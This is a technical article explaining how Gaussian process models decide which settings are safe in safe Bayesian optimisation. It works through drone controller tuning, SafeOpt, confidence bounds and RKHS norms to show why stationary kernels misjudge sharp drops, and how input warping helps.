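# Stationary kernels, uneven safety functions and overconfident deep kernels in Gaussian process safety models

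## How does a Gaussian process decide that an action is safe?

Safe exploration means learning how a system behaves by experimenting on it, without running any experiment that does damage. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller can crash the robot, and a clinician adjusting a brain stimulator can hurt the patient. A common approach is to fit a statistical model to the experiments so far and permit a new one only if the model predicts an outcome above a safety limit, with some margin to spare. The model is usually a Gaussian process, a form of regression that attaches an error bar to every prediction. The width of the error bars depends on the kernel, a function the engineer chooses beforehand to describe how quickly the unknown quantity can change between one setting and the next. The usual kernels assume that this quantity changes at the same rate everywhere, which is false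 where a safe plateau ends in a sharp drop.

### A drone with two gains

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, to move one metre along one axis quickly and smoothly. Two numbers, called gains, set its behaviour. One determines how hard the drone corrects an error in position, and the other determines how strongly it damps its own speed. The team had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software, so they could score a pair of gains only by flying the drone with them for five seconds. They searched a grid of 10,000 pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, and deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. They already knew that one pair, (−0.4, −0.4), flew badly but stably.

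The *safety function* $g(x)$ is an unknown function of the setting $x$, and a setting is safe if $g(x) \ge h$ for some threshold $h$. The *safety boundary* is the set of settings where $g$ crosses $h$. For the drone, the team used the performance score itself as $g$, since an unstable controller typically scores far worse than a stable one over a long enough flight. They set $h$ slightly below the score of the starting pair, because a threshold equal to that score would have prevented the method from declaring any neighbouring pair safe. Performance is not always a good measure of safety, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to separate safety functions, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. In either version, the engineer must supply an *initial safe set* $S_0$ of one or more settings known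 on independent grounds to be safe, because the method cannot certify the first flight.

### From measurements to error bars

A Gaussian process treats the function's values at different inputs as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the process. Most users set the mean function to zero. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. When the covariance is high, a measurement at $x$ gives a lot of information about the value at $x'$.

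Suppose the engineer has made $n$ measurements $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$. Conditioning on them gives another Gaussian process, whose mean and variance have closed forms:

$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \mathbf{y}$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}_n(x)$$

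The matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, and the vector $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each measured input. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance is the prior variance $k(x,x)$ minus a term that grows with the correlation between $x$ and the data.

The measured values $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the first formula but not the second. With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance therefore depends only on where the measurements were taken, and readings that vary wildly give the same variance as flat readings at the same locations. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) notes that, as a result, a rule that always samples where the variance is largest makes no use of the results it collects.

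### Stationary kernels

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that ran this kind of optimisation on real hardware, and found two kernel families in most common use. One is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

and the other is the Matérn family, which for the drone took the form

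$$k(x,x') = \kappa^2 \left(1 + \sqrt{3}\,r\right) e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\ell}.$$

The *lengthscale* $\ell$ is the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated. At a distance of one lengthscale, the correlation is 0.61 under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.48 under this Matérn kernel; at three lengthscales, it is 0.01 and 0.03. The *amplitude* $\kappa$ sets the expected size of the function. Under the prior, each value has a 68 per cent chance of lying within $\kappa$ of zero. The ratio $\kappa/\ell$ determines how steep the function can plausibly be. Matérn kernels have one more parameter, $\nu$, which controls smoothness and equals 3/2 in the formula above. Smaller values of $\nu$ give rougher functions, and as $\nu$ grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential, whose sample functions are infinitely differentiable.

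Both formulas are *stationary* kernels because they depend on $x$ and $x'$ only through the difference $x - x'$. Shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves the covariance unchanged, so one lengthscale and one amplitude apply across the whole input space. A user can give each gain its own lengthscale, as Stenger and colleagues recommend, but the kernel remains stationary because each lengthscale applies everywhere along its axis. A *non-stationary* kernel also depends on where the two points lie.

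A safety function can need a non-stationary kernel even if it never changes over time. Two flights with the same gains may give the same score, up to noise, while the score changes slowly across one region of the gains and abruptly across another. Change over time is a separate problem. As an actuator wears, a safe pair of gains can become unsafe and old measurements can become outdated. Engineers deal with this by adding time to the kernel as an input or by discarding old data.

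### The lower confidence bound and SafeOpt

With a mean and a standard deviation at every input, the safety rule takes one line. Try $x$ only if

$$\mu_n(x) - \beta\,\sigma_n(x) \ge h.$$

The left-hand side is the *lower confidence bound*, and the multiplier $\beta$ sets the caution.

The choice of kernel affects which inputs count as safe. For example, consider the Matérn kernel above with $\kappa = 1$, a threshold of 0, $\beta = 2$, and a single noiseless measurement of 2. At an input whose correlation with the measured one is $\rho$, the mean is $2\rho$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the lower bound is at least zero when $\rho$ is at least 0.71. The kernel falls to that value at 0.62 lengthscales, so exactly the inputs within this radius count as safe. Doubling the assumed lengthscale doubles the radius without any further evidence, and switching to the squared-exponential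 kernel increases it to 0.83 lengthscales.

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, repeats such a test after every experiment, so that the safe set grows outward from $S_0$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure. The algorithm uses the data so far to compute a lower and an upper bound at every input. It then enlarges the safe set using a Lipschitz constant $L$, a cap on the function's slope that the user must supply. If the lower bound at a safe input exceeds $h$ by some amount, every input within a distance of that amount divided by $L$ must be safe too. The algorithm marks the safe inputs that might still turn out to be the best, because their upper bound reaches the highest lower bound found so far. It also marks the potential expanders, which are safe inputs where a result as good as the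 upper bound would certify at least one new input. It runs the next experiment at the marked input with the widest gap between its bounds, adds the result to the data and starts again.

A reliable upper bound on the slope is hard to obtain, so Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped it. Their version accepts an input as safe when the lower confidence bound at that input is above the threshold, so the decision depends entirely on the Gaussian process. They prove that this change preserves safety as long as the confidence bounds are valid, but concede that full exploration becomes difficult to prove. Neither version can cross an unsafe gap, so a second safe region cut off from the first stays out of reach no matter how good its controllers are.

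On the drone, the first three flights stayed close to the starting pair of gains. Later flights tested widely spaced pairs to extend the safe region, and eventually they clustered around the best gains. In 30 flights, no pair fell below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which samples where the *upper* bound is highest, would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was greatest and the controller is unstable. The success is partly due to a short lengthscale. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 0.05 for both gains because they judged that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 makes the drone fly very differently.

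### The confidence theorem

Whether the rule protects the drone depends on $\beta$. It must be large enough that the true function stays inside the band $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ at every input and after every experiment. The version of the theorem in commonest use comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. Suppose the safety function has an RKHS norm (explained below) of at most $B$, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Set

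$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|g(x) - \mu_{n-1}(x)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n-1}(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } n \ge 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user accepts, and $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the maximum information gain, which is the most information that $n-1$ measurements could give about the function under the kernel. For the usual kernels the statement also needs $\lambda$ to be at least 1, and some papers write $\sqrt{\beta}$ for the multiplier. If the band contains the function, any input whose lower bound is above $h$ is safe, so the entire series of experiments is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

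The *RKHS norm* measures how rough a function is relative to a kernel. Every kernel generates a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), from weighted sums of bumps $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the bump centred at $x_i$. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$. A function that changes gradually needs only small weights, but one that changes abruptly has a larger norm because it needs neighbouring bumps of opposite sign, which nearly cancel and so must be large. With $\kappa = 1$, any function that falls from +1 to −1 over two lengthscales of the Matérn kernel above has a norm of at least 1.5. If the same fall happens over a tenth of a lengthscale, the minimum rises to about 12, or to 20 under the squared-exponential kernel. A bound $B$ on the norm is therefore meaningful only for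 a specified kernel.

The theorem assumes that $g$ is one fixed function and that $B$ is known. Fiedler and colleagues call the need to know $B$ a central obstacle to practical use, because engineers can rarely derive it from what they know about a machine.

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bound of this type, but its constants are very large. For 30 experiments, an information gain of 5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the part of the multiplier that does not involve $B$ is more than 600 in their formula, compared with about 4 in the later one with $R = 1$. Most engineers use neither formula and set $\beta$ to 2 or 3, according to Stenger and colleagues. The drone flew with $\beta = 2$. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a constant value as roughly bounding the chance of failure in each experiment, which is weaker than bounding it over the whole series.

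Fiedler and colleagues tested how badly the shortcut can fail. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitted them with the correct kernel and lengthscale. On average, the band with $\beta = 2$ missed the true function somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets, and the spread between functions was larger than that average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function built in the same way, and 2,862 of the runs tried an unsafe input. A single function cannot give a general failure rate. But the kernel was correct and the slope cap was slightly higher than necessary, which leaves the multiplier as the cause of the failures. For a norm of 10, the theorem requires a $\beta$ above 10.

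### Choosing the kernel's parameters

The lengthscale, the amplitude and the noise variance have to come from somewhere. Practitioners commonly choose them by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the observed data with the unknown function integrated out. Under the model, $\mathbf{y}$ is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance $\mathbf{K}_n + \lambda\mathbf{I}$, so the logarithm of its density is

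$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top(\mathbf{K}_n+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}}_{\text{data fit}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\mathbf{K}_n+\lambda\mathbf{I})}_{\text{complexity penalty}} \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The *data fit* term drops when the readings conflict with the correlations that the kernel assumes. The *complexity penalty* is heavy for a kernel that treats the values as nearly independent, because such a model spreads its probability over many possible data sets. For example, with two readings, $\kappa = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, increasing the lengthscale until the correlation between the two inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.55, whatever the readings are. The data fit improves by 0.33 if the readings agree, at 1 and 1, but worsens by 4 if they disagree, at 1 and −1, in which case the shorter lengthscale scores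 higher overall.

With few data, the maximum can occur at poor parameter values, so Stenger and colleagues recommend a prior that keeps the parameters in a sensible range. Most work on safe exploration goes further and fixes the parameters before the first experiment. The reason, according to Berkenkamp and colleagues, is that the kernel determines which data the algorithm collects, and if those data are then used to change the kernel, the band is no longer guaranteed to contain the true function. The theorem holds for a kernel chosen in advance, and *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) still assumes a predefined kernel and a norm of at most $B$.

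If the kernel parameters are fixed in advance, the safety decision depends on the engineer's guess. The most common guess in the safe-optimisation papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed is a Matérn-3/2 kernel with short lengthscales. At least one of the teams behind those papers reported safety violations that it traced to badly chosen kernel parameters, and Stenger and colleagues see no clear way to choose them well for a truly unknown function.

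## Why does a stationary kernel misjudge a safety function with a sharp drop?

Some safety functions are flat over a broad safe region and then fall below the threshold within a short distance. A stationary kernel models such a function badly because it uses one lengthscale and one amplitude for the whole input space. The resulting error depends on how the engineer chooses the lengthscale. If the engineer fixes it in advance, the error bars don't depend on the measured values. If the engineer fits it to data from both the plateau and the drop, one value has to serve two regions that need different ones. If the data come only from the plateau, as they mostly do in safe exploration, the fitted lengthscale tends to be far too long.

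### A step off the plateau

In this example, a machine has a single setting $x$ and a safety threshold of 0. Its safety function $g(x)$ equals 1 up to $x = 0.2$, falls to −1 at $x = 0.3$ and stays there. An engineer knows only that a noise-free measurement at $x = 0$ gave 1, and wants to know whether $x = 0.3$ is safe. The model has a prior mean of 0 and an amplitude of 1, and the safety rule uses $\beta = 2$.

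Under a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, the correlation between the two settings is

$$\rho = \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.3^2}{2}\right) = 0.956.$$

The posterior mean at $x = 0.3$ is $\rho \times 1 = 0.956$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2} = 0.293$. The lower confidence bound is therefore $0.956 - 2 \times 0.293 = 0.37$, which is above the threshold, so the rule permits the step. The true value is −1, which is 6.7 standard deviations below the mean.

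With a lengthscale of 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.325 and the standard deviation rises to 0.946. The lower bound is −1.57, so the rule forbids the step. But the setting $x = -0.3$, which is on the plateau and safe, is the same distance from the measurement, so it gets the same mean, standard deviation and verdict. After this one measurement, the rule cannot permit the safe step and forbid the dangerous one at any lengthscale. Given a reading of 1, it certifies everything within 0.47 lengthscales in both directions, which is a distance of 0.47 for the longer lengthscale and 0.094 for the shorter one. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found the same effect in its tests of the lengthscale, where smoother models have narrower intervals near the data, which makes the algorithm more likely to pick points farther away.

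More measurements on the plateau make matters worse. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that because the variance doesn't depend on the measured values, the stated uncertainty can easily become unreliable if the Gaussian process is a poor model of the function. Suppose the engineer approaches the edge carefully, measuring at 0.1 and then at 0.2, and reads 1 both times. The table gives the model's predictions for $x = 0.3$ before and after these two readings.

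| Kernel | Lengthscale | Readings of 1 at | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Step to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 0.37 | permitted |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.0024 | 0.995 | permitted |
| Squared exponential | 0.2 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.946 | −1.57 | forbidden |
| Squared exponential | 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.935 | 0.214 | 0.51 | permitted |
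| Matérn-3/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.428 | 0.05 | permitted |
| Matérn-3/2 | 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.096 | 0.79 | permitted |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.579 | −0.42 | forbidden |

In the second row, the true value lies about 830 standard deviations below the mean. Three readings close together shrink the error bar just beyond them, whether the function stays flat there or drops sharply. Even the model with the short lengthscale of 0.2, which ruled out the step after one measurement, allows it after three.

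The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is an extreme case. In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) placed a grid of noise-free measurements on $[1,2]^2$, one corner of the square $[-2,2]^2$, and set the lengthscale to 2. The posterior variance was essentially zero across $[0,1]^2$, where there were no measurements. Under Matérn kernels with the same lengthscale, it rose quickly outside the measured corner. The results differ because the squared-exponential kernel assumes an *analytic* function, whose values near any single point determine its values everywhere. If such a function is exactly flat over an interval, it must be flat everywhere, so a plateau that ends is impossible under the model.

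Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with $\nu$ equal to 3/2 or 5/2 for anyone who has decided to use a stationary kernel. They decline to debate whether a stationary kernel is a reasonable choice, but add in a footnote that it probably is not. In the table, the Matérn kernel's error bars are far wider than the squared exponential's, but with a lengthscale of 1 it still permits the step.

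Negarandeh, Mora and Bostanabad (2025) argue in *SEEK*, a paper that proposes a non-stationary kernel, that pairing a stationary kernel with a flexible mean function improves the predictions but does not fully correct the variance. This is because the mean function does not appear in the variance formula. Building the drop into the mean would also require knowing where the drop is, and safe exploration is needed because nobody knows its location.

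### One lengthscale for two regions

Fitting the lengthscale by marginal likelihood does make the error bars depend on the readings, because the data-fit term contains them. Suppose the engineer tries $x = 0.3$, the machine survives, and the reading is −1, so the four readings are now 1, 1, 1 and −1. With the amplitude still at 1 and no noise, the marginal likelihood of the squared-exponential kernel peaks at a lengthscale of about 0.07. The peak is shallow, and four readings barely distinguish this value from shorter ones. With a lengthscale of 0.07, a single reading of 1 certifies only the settings within 0.03 of where it was taken.

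A short lengthscale gives reasonable uncertainty near the drop but far too much on the plateau. A long lengthscale has the opposite fault. Pramanick and Karvonen describe the two errors in general terms. Too short a lengthscale undersmooths, so the predictions return quickly to the prior mean between measurements and the variance is too large. Too long a lengthscale oversmooths, so the predictions miss local features and the variance is too small. When a function has a flat part and a steep part, the same lengthscale can be too short for the flat part and too long for the steep part. An intermediate value can both blur the drop and waste experiments on the plateau.

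Which fault dominates depends on the mix of data. When many readings come from the plateau and few from the drop, estimating the noise variance along with the lengthscale can result in a fit that treats the low readings as noise and keeps a long lengthscale, which smooths the drop away. More data would help the engineer choose the best compromise, but a stationary kernel would still require one. *Kriging via Variably Scaled Kernels* (Audone, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) states that a fixed stationary kernel gives the process the same degree of smoothness throughout the domain, so it cannot adapt to a function whose smoothness varies. The airfoil and terrain experiments described later have this mixture of gentle and abrupt regions.

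### Data from the plateau alone

A safe-exploration algorithm seldom gets readings such as −1, because it is designed to avoid them. It takes its measurements in the region it has already certified, where the readings are similar. Similar readings favour a long lengthscale, as the two readings of 1 did in the earlier marginal-likelihood example.

If the plateau is perfectly flat, the fitted lengthscale is infinite. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove this for Matérn-type kernels with two or more noise-free readings that all differ from the prior mean by the same amount. As the lengthscale grows, the entries of the kernel matrix all approach the same number and its determinant approaches zero. The complexity penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the determinant, therefore falls without limit. The data-fit term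 stays bounded because a constant function fits the readings, so the likelihood grows without limit. In the limit, the posterior mean equals the common reading and the posterior variance is zero everywhere. For the machine above, the three readings at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would then be enough to certify every setting.

The 2022 proof also covers several obvious remedies. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the lengthscale that best predicts each reading from the others, still gives an infinite value. So does fitting the amplitude together with the lengthscale, or fitting a parametric mean function. Assuming some measurement noise makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the data. But in numerical tests, the fitted lengthscale was still infinite when the assumed noise was large enough, since any set of readings can then be explained as a constant plus noise. A prior on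 the lengthscale can keep the estimate finite, but the prior then largely determines the estimate. Karvonen and Oates also show that when the data are nearly flat, two sets of readings that differ by a tiny amount can lead to very different predictive distributions.

Real readings are never perfectly flat, but the fitted lengthscale can still grow long. Pramanick and Karvonen studied the squared-exponential kernel on functions of one variable that are smoother than the kernel requires, such as *bandlimited* functions, which contain no frequencies above some cutoff. For these functions, the fitted lengthscale grows without limit as readings accumulate, at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of their number. That minimum rate is slow, but the growth occurs wherever the readings are, even if they all lie in one small part of the domain. The fit depends only on the readings, so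 if plateau readings match those of a very smooth function, they give the same long lengthscale even when the safety function drops sharply beyond the plateau's edge.

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied the error bars from a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel whose scale was chosen by marginal likelihood. In a standard idealised model of noisy data, the error bars were misleadingly narrow for a large and representative class of functions. Widening them by a logarithmic factor made their coverage reliable, but only under an additional restriction on the functions.

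Most work on safe exploration fixes the lengthscale before the first experiment, which avoids refitting it as plateau data accumulate. This helps less if the engineer chose the lengthscale by fitting pilot measurements taken around a known safe setting, because those measurements also come from the plateau.

### The norm of a cliff

The confidence theorem does allow for sharp drops, through the norm bound $B$ in its multiplier. The link between the norm and the model's error is easiest to see without noise. In that case, as Pramanick and Karvonen explain, the posterior standard deviation at $x$ is exactly the worst error that the best linear prediction from the readings can make at $x$ for a function of norm 1. A function with a larger norm can produce a proportionally larger error, which gives the bound that Audone and colleagues state:

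$$|g(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \|g\|\,\sigma_n(x).$$

The inequality also implies that if a prediction misses $g$ by some number of standard deviations, the norm of $g$ is at least that number. Under the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, the miss of 6.7 standard deviations means that the norm is at least 6.7, and the miss of 830 standard deviations after three readings raises this minimum to 830.

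For Matérn kernels, one can work out how the norm grows as the drop gets steeper. What follows is a derivation from standard formulas rather than a published result. Take a single input and a stationary kernel $k(x,x') = \Phi(x-x')$, and let a hat denote the Fourier transform, which splits a function into frequencies $\omega$. The squared norm is

$$\|g\|^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int \frac{|\hat g(\omega)|^2}{\hat\Phi(\omega)}\,d\omega.$$

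Frequencies that are rare under the kernel, where $\hat\Phi$ is small, therefore contribute heavily. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, lengthscale $\ell$ and amplitude 1,

$$\hat\Phi(\omega) = C_\nu\,\ell\,\left(2\nu + \ell^2\omega^2\right)^{-(\nu+1/2)},$$

where the constant $C_\nu$ depends only on $\nu$.

Now suppose that $g$ falls by a height $\Delta$ over a width $w$ much smaller than $\ell$. Near the edge, write $g(x) = \Delta\, s(x/w)$ plus a constant, where $s$ is a fixed smooth curve that falls by 1 and levels off on both sides. Let $r = s'$ be its slope. The slope of $g$ is $(\Delta/w)\,r(x/w)$, and its Fourier transform is $\Delta\,\hat r(w\omega)$. Differentiating a function multiplies its transform by $i\omega$, so

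$$|\hat g(\omega)|^2 = \frac{\Delta^2\,|\hat r(w\omega)|^2}{\omega^2}.$$

A narrow drop contains frequencies up to about $1/w$, most of them far above $1/\ell$. At those frequencies, $(2\nu + \ell^2\omega^2)^{\nu+1/2}$ is close to $(\ell|\omega|)^{2\nu+1}$. Inserting both expressions into the norm and substituting $u = w\omega$ gives

$$\|g\|^2 \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\pi C_\nu}\left(\frac{\ell}{w}\right)^{2\nu}\int |\hat r(u)|^2\,|u|^{2\nu-1}\,du.$$

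The remaining integral depends on the shape of the drop and on $\nu$, but not on the drop's width. The low frequencies that this approximation neglects add an amount that does not grow as the drop narrows. So the squared norm is of order $\Delta^2(\ell/w)^{2\nu}$, and the norm is of order $\Delta(\ell/w)^{\nu}$. When the drop is ten times narrower than the lengthscale, the factor $(\ell/w)^\nu$ is about 32 for $\nu = 3/2$ and 316 for $\nu = 5/2$, so the same drop has a larger norm under a smoother kernel.

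A direct calculation agrees with this. Suppose a function has the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 at four equally spaced inputs, so that it is level before and after the drop. Its norm under the Matérn-3/2 kernel must be at least 2.0 if the inputs are one lengthscale apart and at least 28 if they are a tenth of a lengthscale apart. This increase is 14-fold, not the 32-fold given by the power law, because the power law holds only once the drop is much narrower than the lengthscale. Making the spacing ten times smaller again multiplies the minimum norm by 31.

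The engineer has to choose one $B$ for the whole function. A function that stays at 1 along a plateau one lengthscale long has a norm of only about 1.2 over that stretch. Raising $B$ to 28 to account for the cliff makes the plateau almost impossible to explore, because a reading of 1 then certifies settings only within 0.02 lengthscales, compared with 0.32 for $\beta = 2$. If the engineer instead chooses $B$ to fit the plateau, the true function violates the theorem's assumption and the guarantee no longer applies. The later discussion of safety guarantees covers one way to avoid this choice, which is to bound the norm separately over subregions.

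For the squared-exponential kernel, the norm's weight on high frequencies grows as $\exp(\ell^2\omega^2/2)$, which is faster than any power, so even some perfectly smooth drops have an infinite norm. Pramanick and Karvonen cite a theorem that a bell-shaped bump with lengthscale $\ell_1$ belongs to the kernel's family of functions only if the kernel's own lengthscale is less than $\sqrt{2}\,\ell_1$. The norm formula gives the same condition for a drop whose slope is bell-shaped. If the standard deviation of the bell is less than about 0.71 kernel lengthscales, no finite $B$ can bound the norm.

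### Steep drops and true jumps

A safety function might have a true jump instead of a steep but continuous drop. For example, it might take one value up to the edge of an obstacle, where a robot arm clears it, and another immediately beyond, where the arm hits it. The family of functions generated by a continuous stationary kernel, such as the Matérn or squared exponential, contains only continuous functions. A function with a jump therefore has no finite norm under any of these kernels, however short the lengthscale, and the theorem has no valid $B$. This is consistent with the formula above, in which the norm grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero.

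A Matérn kernel can still provide a guarantee for a steep continuous drop if the drop's corners are rounded. A straight ramp with sharp corners has an infinite norm under the Matérn-3/2 kernel, because the corners contain too much high frequency for the integral that defines the norm to converge. Rounding them makes the norm finite but possibly very large. A finite set of readings cannot show whether the function slopes or jumps. If the readings are 1 at 0.2 and −1 at 0.3, either is possible between those points, and the engineer must decide from the physics of the machine which assumption is acceptable.

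Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, confirm in numerical experiments that an invalid norm bound leads to significant safety violations. They propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on a cap on the slope and a bound on the noise, with the Gaussian process used only to guide the search. A slope cap is easier to interpret and grows only in proportion to the steepness of the drop, but it is still one number for the entire input space. In the worked example, the function falls by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so the cap must be at least 20, and for a true jump no finite cap exists. With a cap of 20, a noise-free reading of 1 is enough to certify settings only within 0.05, on the plateau as well as at the edge.

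### Can the engineer simply be more cautious?

A stationary kernel can be made safe here with a short enough lengthscale or a large enough $\beta$, because either change widens the band everywhere, including at the edge of the plateau. After three readings, a lengthscale of 0.2 was short enough for the Matérn kernel but not for the squared-exponential kernel.

The squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.2 can prevent the engineer from exploring safe settings. Suppose the machine accepts settings only in steps of 0.1. After the first reading of 1, the lower bound at the neighbouring setting $x = 0.1$ is −0.06, just under the threshold, and by symmetry the same is true at $x = -0.1$. No new setting passes the test, and repeating a noise-free measurement adds no information, so the search ends at its first setting even though both neighbours are safe. Fiedler and colleagues warn in their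 longer study that the theoretical error bounds can be so conservative that they prevent all exploration, even when the engineer has everything needed to compute them.

In less extreme cases, caution slows the search. With steps a fifth as long, covering the same plateau takes roughly five times as many experiments in one dimension and roughly 25 times as many in two. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that threshold violations occurred mainly while the algorithm was probing the boundary of its safe set. A wider band, a more conservative lengthscale or a stricter threshold can reduce these violations but typically requires more evaluations. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable in hardware tuning and recommends physical interlocks and emergency shutdown conditions alongside the algorithm. Any method faces this trade-off,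 but a stationary kernel makes it worse than necessary because the extra caution also applies far from the drop.

Another option is to adjust the caution during the search. SafeOpt fixes its multipliers in advance, but *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposes raising the multiplier when the rate of safety violations exceeds the permitted level. This needs no assumptions about the safety function, and it suits applications that can tolerate some violations. The multiplier still scales the whole band, so a violation at the edge of the plateau also makes the rule more cautious in the middle.

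## How does input warping fix uneven smoothness, and where does it stop working?

With a stationary kernel, any extra caution at the edge of a plateau also applies in the middle. Input warping lets the caution differ between the two while keeping the same kernel. It transforms the input with a function $w$ that stretches the space where the safety function changes quickly and compresses it where the function changes slowly, then applies the stationary kernel to the transformed inputs. A logarithmic axis is a familiar warp that gives the interval from 0.001 to 0.01 the same length as the interval from 0.1 to 1.

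### The slope of the warp

The warped kernel is

$$k_w(x,x') = k\big(w(x),\, w(x')\big).$$

Any function $w$ gives a valid kernel, because $k_w$ is just the covariance of the original process at the points $w(x)$ and $w(x')$. For two inputs close together, $w(x) - w(x') \approx w'(x)\,(x-x')$, where $w'$ is the slope of the warp. Inserting this into the squared-exponential kernel gives

$$k_w(x,x') \approx \kappa^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\,\big(\ell/w'(x)\big)^2}\right),$$

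so the local lengthscale is the base lengthscale divided by the slope:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\ell}{w'(x)}.$$

For the logarithmic warp $w(x) = \ln x$, the slope is $1/x$ and the local lengthscale is $\ell x$, which is ten times longer at 0.1 than at 0.01. With a single input, an engineer who knows the lengthscale needed at each point can integrate $\ell/\ell(x)$ to get the warp.

For the machine whose safety function is 1 up to $x = 0.2$ and −1 from $x = 0.3$ onwards, with one reading of 1 at $x = 0$, we can use a warp with a slope of 1 up to 0.2 and 5 beyond. This shortens a base lengthscale of 1 to 0.2 past the edge of the plateau. The warp moves the setting $x = 0.3$ to $w(0.3) = 0.2 + 5 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. Its correlation with the reading is $\exp(-0.7^2/2) = 0.783$ and the standard deviation is 0.622, so the lower bound is $0.783 - 2 \times 0.622 = -0.46$ and the rule forbids the step. The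 safe setting $x = -0.3$ is still 0.3 from the reading, so its lower bound is still 0.37 and the rule permits it. Without the warp, any single lengthscale would give both settings the same lower bound, because they are equally far from the reading, and the rule would have to permit both or forbid both.

| Base kernel, lengthscale 1, with the warp | Readings of 1 at | Step to | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Verdict |
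|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0 | −0.3 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 0.37 | permitted |
| Squared exponential | 0 | 0.3 | 0.783 | 0.622 | −0.46 | forbidden |
| Squared exponential | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.986 | 0.075 | 0.84 | permitted |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.658 | 0.753 | −0.85 | forbidden |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.770 | 0.525 | −0.28 | forbidden |

The third row shows that a correctly placed warp is not always enough. After three readings on the plateau, the squared-exponential kernel extrapolates with so little uncertainty that the rule permits the fatal step, even though the warp has moved that step five times further from the last reading. The warp's slope would have to be about 11 to prevent this. With the Matérn kernel, the same warp is enough.

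A warp also reduces the RKHS norm used in the confidence theorem. If the warp has slope $m$ at a drop, the drop becomes $m$ times wider in the new coordinates. By the power law derived earlier for Matérn kernels, the norm then falls by a factor of about $m^\nu$, provided the stretched drop is still much narrower than the lengthscale. For a slope of 5 and $\nu = 3/2$, the factor is about 11.

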